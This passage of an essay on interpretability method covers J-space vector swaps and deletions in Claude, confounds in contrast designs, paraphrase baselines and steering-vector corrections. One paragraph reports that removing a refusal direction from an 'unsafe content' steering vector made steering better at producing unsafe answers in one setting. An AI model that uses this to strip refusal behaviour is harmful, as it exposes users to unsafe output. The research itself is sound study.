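Across eight passages, the swap changed the named language and the answers to the related questions on essentially every trial. It had little effect on the last two tasks.

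The first five tasks use the same passage, so its words, topic and length can't explain the difference. The lens also showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the swap had something to exchange each time. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the result as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reports and flexible reasoning.

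The prompts also differ in wording and in the length of answer they require, from one word to a paragraph. Gurnee and colleagues chose the direction for its tendency to make the model say "Spanish", so it is almost bound to affect the naming task, as they acknowledge. The answers "Bonjour" and "Franc" are more informative, because the swapped vector was not chosen to promote these words.

The choice of direction also makes it less surprising that the continuation didn't change. A direction that makes a model write in Spanish would raise the scores of thousands of Spanish words, while the lens's vector promotes the language's English name, "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues also made the swap only at the question, so the model could still read the language from the passage itself. The last task is weak evidence too, since exchanging Spanish and French still leaves two languages, so "Yes" remains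 the right answer.

The result is a single dissociation. Continuing a text in its language may be harder to disrupt than naming that language, since every word of the passage indicates its language. A double dissociation would also require a direction that changes the language of the continuation but not the language the model names.

### Counting characters and avoiding a word

In a similar experiment, the model read a text with lines of a fixed width. It had to continue the text, state how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. The lens showed almost no numbers when the model continued the text, although the model broke the lines in the right places. Numbers appeared when the model had to state the length, and they appeared at even more tokens when it had to give the first letter.

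In the first-letter task, the correct answer for "46" is "F", which separates the number from the response. Exchanging the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S", but didn't move the line breaks. That last result is nearly automatic if the activation contains none of the number vectors, because there is nothing to exchange. The more important point is that the model can use the line's length without the lens showing it.

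In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache suggested a task in which the same input calls for opposite responses. A passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, but not France, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the "France" vector in different layers. In the later layers of the J-space's range, this made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if these layers prepare the response. In the earlier layers, the deletion hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but when asked for a different country, the model said "France" about five times as often.

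Deleting the early "France" vector did not make the word "France" easier to avoid, as it should have if the vector only prepared that word. This is the best evidence in the study that at least some of the vectors do more than prepare an output, even though the researchers selected them for their effect on outputs. The deletion also left the passage and its wording intact. However, the two instructions still differ in difficulty, since avoiding a country means finding it and then choosing another.

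### Deleting the most active vectors

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the lens's ten most active vectors at every token. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next words to avoid just deleting the answer. They also deleted random directions as a control, and used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the size of the effects.

Deleting the vectors over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions, like the one about the spider, from near the maximum to almost zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Across 14 tasks, the altered model did almost as well as the intact Haiku model on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a given text, but much worse on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions.

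Gurnee and colleagues interpret the difference between affected and unaffected tasks as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Answer format also explains some of this difference, because many of the unaffected tasks only require choosing an option or copying text, while the affected ones mostly require producing new words. Sparing the likely next words doesn't remove this confound, since the lens also measures effects on later words.

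Mathematics problems provide a better comparison. The deletion impaired the model much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer the same problems directly. The longer replies were more robust, so having to produce more text can't explain the difference. Writing down the steps probably gave the model another place to keep intermediate results.

The researchers also asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Deleting the ten most active vectors in the first third of the J-space's range made the replies more mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size had little effect. But before the deletion, the lens had often shown words such as "thinking" and "feeling", and removing vectors that promote these words should reduce such language whatever the reports are based on. The same change appeared when the models described another person waiting for bad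 news, so it isn't specific to reports about themselves and doesn't show that those reports are accurate.

### A workspace or a measure of output

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory of how the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The theory identifies consciousness with this availability, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They also list differences between the model and the brain, such as the model's lack of recurrent loops, and note that researchers still have to show that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and some of the experiments answered their questions.

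The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that the comparison is nearly circular. Researchers who define the J-space by how strongly it is linked to verbal output will naturally find that it supports reports and that later layers use it. The newsletter adds that the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final output matrix directly to earlier layers, finds much of the same structure.

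This objection is strong against the naming results but weaker against others. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate concept from a difference of means, without the lens, and then split it into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of trials, though it made up only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on 6% when they kept the concept's J-space content fixed. The split still depended on the lens, but the answers were not the words the lens had used to define the concept.

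One test of all-or-nothing entry also worked without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the initial vectors of two countries in different proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture, but from about the layer where the J-space begins, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The Intrinsic Perspective replies that a model has to commit to one interpretation at some point, so the switch alone doesn't show that there is a workspace.

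The newsletter also questions the division into early layers, a workspace and output layers. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and say the transitions are more gradual in some models. An outside analysis of open models, which used Anthropic's code but wasn't an exact replication, didn't find three sharply separated blocks. Other results do seem to extend beyond Claude. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings in an open model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).

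## A worked design that varies input, task and answer separately

Researchers who suspect a confound usually run a second experiment to look for it, but they can also vary the suspected factors separately from the start. Suppose they want to know whether one unit of a language model represents that a character's belief is false. The numbers in this example are invented.

A critical prompt might read: "Anna puts her keys in the drawer and leaves the room. Ben moves the keys to the box. Where does Anna think the keys are?" Anna's belief is false, and the right answer is "drawer". In the control prompt, Anna stays and watches Ben, so her belief is true and the right answer is "box". The two prompts therefore differ both in whether Anna's belief is true and in which answer is right.

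### Four stories

Let F be 1 if the belief is false, and let R be 1 if the right answer is "drawer". To vary the two independently, the researchers also need a false belief with the answer "box" and a true belief with the answer "drawer". They get both by having the keys start in the box and end up in the drawer. Suppose the unit's average activation just before the answer is 2.0 when F and R are both 0. A false belief adds 1.0, the answer "drawer" adds 3.0, and the two together add another 0.5:

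| | Answer "box" (R = 0) | Answer "drawer" (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (F = 0) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| False belief (F = 1) | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The simple pair compares only two of these cells and gives 6.5 − 2.0 = 4.5. A unit that ignored beliefs and responded only to the answer could give the same 4.5. With all four cells, the researchers can calculate

average effect of F = [(3.0 − 2.0) + (6.5 − 5.0)] / 2 = 1.25

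average effect of R = [(5.0 − 2.0) + (6.5 − 3.0)] / 2 = 3.25

interaction = 6.5 − 3.0 − 5.0 + 2.0 = 0.5

Most of the 4.5 therefore comes from the answer. The two averages add up to 4.5 because each contains half of the interaction.

Crossing the factors takes fewer prompts than it seems to, because every prompt helps estimate both average effects. Suppose the researchers use 400 prompts, and activations within a cell have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 0.2 for each average effect but 0.4 for the interaction. An average effect of 1.25 would be clear, while an interaction of 0.5 could easily be noise. Halving the interaction's standard error would take four times as many prompts.

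Adding more prompts also can't resolve an ambiguity in the interaction. The keys end up in the box in the cells with 2.0 and 6.5, and in the drawer in the other two. The interaction, (2.0 + 6.5) − (3.0 + 5.0) = 0.5, is exactly the difference between these two kinds of story, so a unit that responded 0.25 more to stories ending with the keys in the box would also produce it. An answer key that assigns the letters A and B to the containers in either order would separate the interaction from the keys' location. But the interaction between the belief and the letter would then coincide with which letter stands for that location. The prompt determines the right answer, so researchers can't set the belief and the answer independently without changing something else.

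### Asking a different question

The same four stories can also end with "Where are the keys?" This gives eight prompts with the following answers:

| Keys move | Anna | Where does Anna think they are? | Where are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| from drawer to box | leaves | drawer | box |
| from drawer to box | stays | box | box |
| from box to drawer | leaves | box | drawer |
| from box to drawer | stays | drawer | drawer |

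With the location question, the researchers can change Anna's belief without changing the answer or the containers. Suppose the average effect of a false belief is 1.25 with the belief question and 0.5 with the location question. A change in the answer can't explain the 0.5. It could come from the word "leaves", or the model might track Anna's belief even when the question isn't about it. The remaining 0.75 appears only when the question makes the belief relevant. Subtracting the 0.5 as a confound would be risky, because a unit that always represented false beliefs would have the same effect with both questions, and the subtraction would remove that effect entirely.

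Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind. Each prompt states three facts: whether A connects to B, whether B connects to C and whether A connects to C. One question asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether A connects directly to C. The facts and the tokens for "true" and "false" stay the same across the two questions. Mohapatra and Bassett changed the activations for one fact from "absent" to "present", or the reverse, and measured the effect on the answer. They then subtracted the effect of control changes of the same size, made by shuffling the numbers in the original change and randomly flipping their signs. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, changing a fact affected the answer more when the question depended on that fact. This interaction between fact and question is the experiment's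 main result.

A false-belief question may also require ignoring the keys' actual location. Experiments on people have separated this demand from reasoning about beliefs. *Psychosis-Proneness and Neural Correlates of Self-Inhibition in Theory of Mind* uses film clips in which a man switches two boxes while a woman is out of the room, and viewers answer a question about her belief or about where an object is. One condition requires viewers to reason about her belief and suppress their own perspective, a second requires only the reasoning, and a third requires neither. In a prompt for a language model, Ben could move the keys "somewhere else". Anna's belief would still be false, but the prompt would not name an actual location that the model had to ignore.

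### Wording and the number of cells

So far, the belief has always depended on whether Anna leaves or stays. To check whether the unit responds to the word "leaves", the researchers can add stories in which she always leaves, either before or after Ben moves the keys. Suppose the effect of a false belief is 1.6 with the original wording and 0.9 with the new wording. The average is still 1.25, but the difference of 0.7 suggests that part of the original effect came from the wording. The new wording also has a confound, because the keys' new location comes later in the story, and so closer to the question, when the belief is false.

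The format of the answer may matter too. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), three models were much more decided on the same causal questions when they chose between A and B than when they answered "Yes" or "No". Each additional factor with two levels doubles the number of cells:

| Factors | Cells | Effects and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and answer | 4 | 3 |
| Adding the question | 8 | 7 |
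| Adding the wording | 16 | 15 |
| Adding the answer format | 32 | 31 |

With 400 prompts and 16 cells, each cell has 25 prompts. The average effects are as precise as before, because each one compares 200 prompts with the other 200. But a comparison between two single cells now has a standard error of 0.57. Testing all 31 effects at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average, even if no effect were real. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which few effects would answer their question.

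### An edit of equal size

Testing two wordings still leaves many untested, and any edit might change a model's output somewhat. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit is a compound treatment. Changing a patient from male to female in a prompt, for example, also changes particular words and their statistics. Researchers can't attribute the whole effect to gender unless they know how much an edit that preserves the meaning would have changed the output.

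Yang and colleagues compare each edit to a prompt with a paraphrase of the same prompt that changes about the same share of tokens. On 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases. The paraphrases changed it in 14.1%, a difference that chance could explain. In a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

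The paraphrase and the edit of interest need to change similar amounts of text. On one medical question, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit of interest could hide a real effect, and one that changes much less could make an ordinary reaction to new wording look like a specific effect.

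Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset of patient descriptions with edits to gender and style. The MedPerturb paper had reported that these edits influence models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. Only 5 tests were significant against the matched paraphrases. All 5 involved edits that made the language more expressive, in the smaller model, and none involved gender edits.

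The test could have missed an effect of gender in these models, because it used only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the threshold for detecting an effect too high. But it can detect an obvious effect. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's.

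The method also detected a smaller but real bias in two Qwen3 models, which were asked whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the logit for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The difference between the two logits varied so much between biographies (a standard deviation of about 15 to 20) that a shift of 0.5 rarely reversed its sign.

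The biographies also show that an effect can be "larger than a paraphrase" in its typical size or in its average across stories. Suppose a false belief raises the unit's activation by 0.5 in every story, while a paraphrase raises or lowers it by 1 at random. The paraphrase has the larger effect on each story, but its effects average out to about 0, while those of the false belief average 0.5. A difference of means measures the average shift, so the researchers should compare signed averages as well as the size of the changes.

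A paraphrase baseline measures a model's general sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't remove the effect of a particular word that always accompanies the factor. A unit that responds to "leaves" would react more to that word than to most paraphrases, so it would pass the test. The problem would show up only in the stories in which Anna always leaves.

### When one topic dominates

Researchers often work with existing texts and can't fill every cell equally. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a simple example from image generation. If most of the old people in the prompts are men, a direction meant to change a person's age also changes their gender. If age and gender add up, the difference of means is

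d = age + (share of men among the old − share of men among the young) · gender

With shares of 90% and 50%, d contains 0.4 of the full difference between men and women. Balanced pairs make the second term zero.

If the imbalance is already in the data, researchers can try to remove it from the direction afterwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this on ten concepts in an October 2026 experiment. The researchers sorted prompts into five topics and built two sets of examples of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% from a single topic. They steered a model with a direction from each set and scored the generated text for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

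Without any correction, the score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. The cosine between the skewed direction and the topic direction was 0.849, so the researchers were mostly steering towards the topic. They tried two corrections. If u is the topic direction and has length 1, the first is

corrected d = d − (u · d) u

This raised the score to 0.583, but it assumes that the researchers know u and that u contains no part of the concept. The second correction, the paper's own method, needs no topic labels. It keeps the part of d that lies along directions in which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. This method reached 0.543, 88% of its score with the natural mix, and the cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071.

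The second correction assumes that the confound also varies among the other concepts. The method tends to discard the topic direction if the other concepts' examples vary along it more than the target's do, but it keeps a confound that occurs only with the target, because that confound looks like part of the concept. The experiment was also a favourable case, because the researchers defined the topics by clustering activations, which ensured that the topics could be told apart by their activations.

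Projection fails when the confound makes up nearly the whole difference. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a direction meant to reduce bias mostly made models choose the "unknown" option more often. Projecting out an estimated direction for non-committal answers didn't fix this. The paper attributes the failure to the contrast direction being the same as the direction for non-committal answers, so it contained little else that was useful. The simple pair about Anna's keys has the same weakness. Belief and answer always change together, so an answer direction estimated from these pairs is also the belief direction, and projecting it out removes both.

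A direction for the answer therefore has to come from elsewhere. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* lists one option, which is to remove from d its components along the vectors the model uses to compute its logits. This would remove the direct push towards "drawer" but could miss earlier steps in preparing the answer. Cross-rule transfer would show whether the corrected direction still favours one answer.

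### Splitting the difference into parts

A difference of means might contain several useful directions as well as confounds. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, try to separate them without deciding beforehand what they are:

1. Record activations at every token of the responses in a critical and a control dataset.
2. Match each critical activation with the most similar control activation in the same batch, and subtract.
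3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few of 16 learned directions.
4. Steer a model with each direction, and have another language model describe the effect.

The matching is meant to pair activations for the same or similar tokens, so that the subtraction leaves mainly the effect of context.

One test used biomedical questions and their answers as the critical texts, and general instructions and their answers as the control texts. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the method found directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with the ordinary difference of means produced a mixture of these and other topics. Each separate direction had a more consistent effect across instructions. The concepts it added had an average similarity of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the difference of means.

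The method also found directions for refusing requests inside a vector that was meant to represent unsafe content. Removing one of them made steering with the vector much more effective at producing unsafe answers in one setting, but had almost no effect in another. So at least some of the parts the method finds influence behaviour.

Other sets of parts are possible. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, the effects were about as consistent, but the directions differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the new "biomedical" directions concerned climate change. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the number of directions, the sample and the autoencoder's random starting point. They also use language models to interpret the directions and have no human labels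 to check the interpretations against.

The method assumes that each difference is a sum of a few directions whose amounts vary between examples. In the simple pair about Anna's keys, every difference contains the belief and the answer in the same proportion, so the autoencoder would probably learn one direction for both. With all four stories, some differences contain the belief plus the answer, and others contain the belief minus the answer. Splitting a difference can reveal factors that researchers hadn't thought of, but it still needs examples in which those factors vary separately.

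### Interactions depend on the scale

Measuring probability can create an interaction between factors whose effects on the logits simply add up, much as a scanner signal that levels off does. Suppose each of two factors raises the logit difference between two answers by 2, starting from 0:

| | Neither | One factor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of the first answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

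The logit difference rises by 2 in each step, from 0 to 2 and then to 4, so it shows no interaction. The probability rises by about 0.38 in the first step and only about 0.10 in the second, which gives an interaction of about −0.28.

In the example of Anna's keys, the interaction changes sign with the scale: it is 0.5 for the raw activations but ln 6.5 − ln 3.0 − ln 5.0 + ln 2.0 = −0.14 for their logarithms. Raw activations are probably the better scale here, because later components compute weighted sums of them. An interaction that reverses an effect, such as a false belief raising the activation with one answer and lowering it with the other, is safer evidence because no rescaling that preserves the order of the values can remove it.

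The same question comes up for reaction times. *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech* describes a task that crosses characters' beliefs (true or false) with their desires (to approach or avoid something). People were slowest when a false belief was combined with a desire to avoid, but the combined delay was smaller than the sum of the two separate delays. Taking logarithms wouldn't remove this shortfall, because it would be even larger on that scale.

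For patching, Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an exact condition. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is zero whenever their effects on the output measure add up, however different the two prompts are. Otherwise its size is at most

change in the component × change in the rest × maximum curvature

where the curvature measures how far the output departs from a straight-line response. The condition explains why some test models look unusually simple. In 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, every interaction was practically zero. A method that assumes additive effects could do well on such models and still fail on a trained one.

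### Where crossing fails

Some factors can't vary independently of the answer. If the question is "Is Anna's belief false?", the answer is "Yes" for every false belief and "No" for every true one. Researchers can tell the model to swap "Yes" and "No", but this adds an unusual instruction. Logical rules cause a similar problem. In one of Mohapatra and Bassett's tasks, the answer is "true" only if two connections both exist. Only one of the four combinations has that answer, so the interaction between the connections coincides with a change of answer. Mohapatra and Bassett avoided this by starting from two prompts with the answer "false". The first connection was missing in both, and the second existed in only one. In two models they had trained on such tasks, they made the same change to an early attention head for each prompt. A later head responded more strongly when the second connection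 existed, which is when adding the first could change the answer.

Other combinations are possible but unnatural. A researcher who wants Anna to hold a false belief without being absent might write that she watches Ben move the keys to the box and still thinks they are in the drawer. A model may treat such a sentence as a mistake or a trick. If its oddness adds 2.0 to the unit's activation in one cell of a two-by-two design, the estimated interaction changes by 2.0 and each average effect by 1.0. A more natural version would have Anna asleep in the room while Ben moves the keys. When no natural version exists, it is better to leave the cell empty and estimate fewer effects.

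Even a successful crossed design may not give a single number for each process, because the processes depend on each other. When Mohapatra and Bassett changed only the question, one head's influence on a later head in a small Falcon model more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on a late site in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. An average over the two questions would not describe the head's influence under either one. This matters more in some models than in others. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using either measurements from the matching task or the average over both tasks. Compared with the average, the matching measurements reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B.
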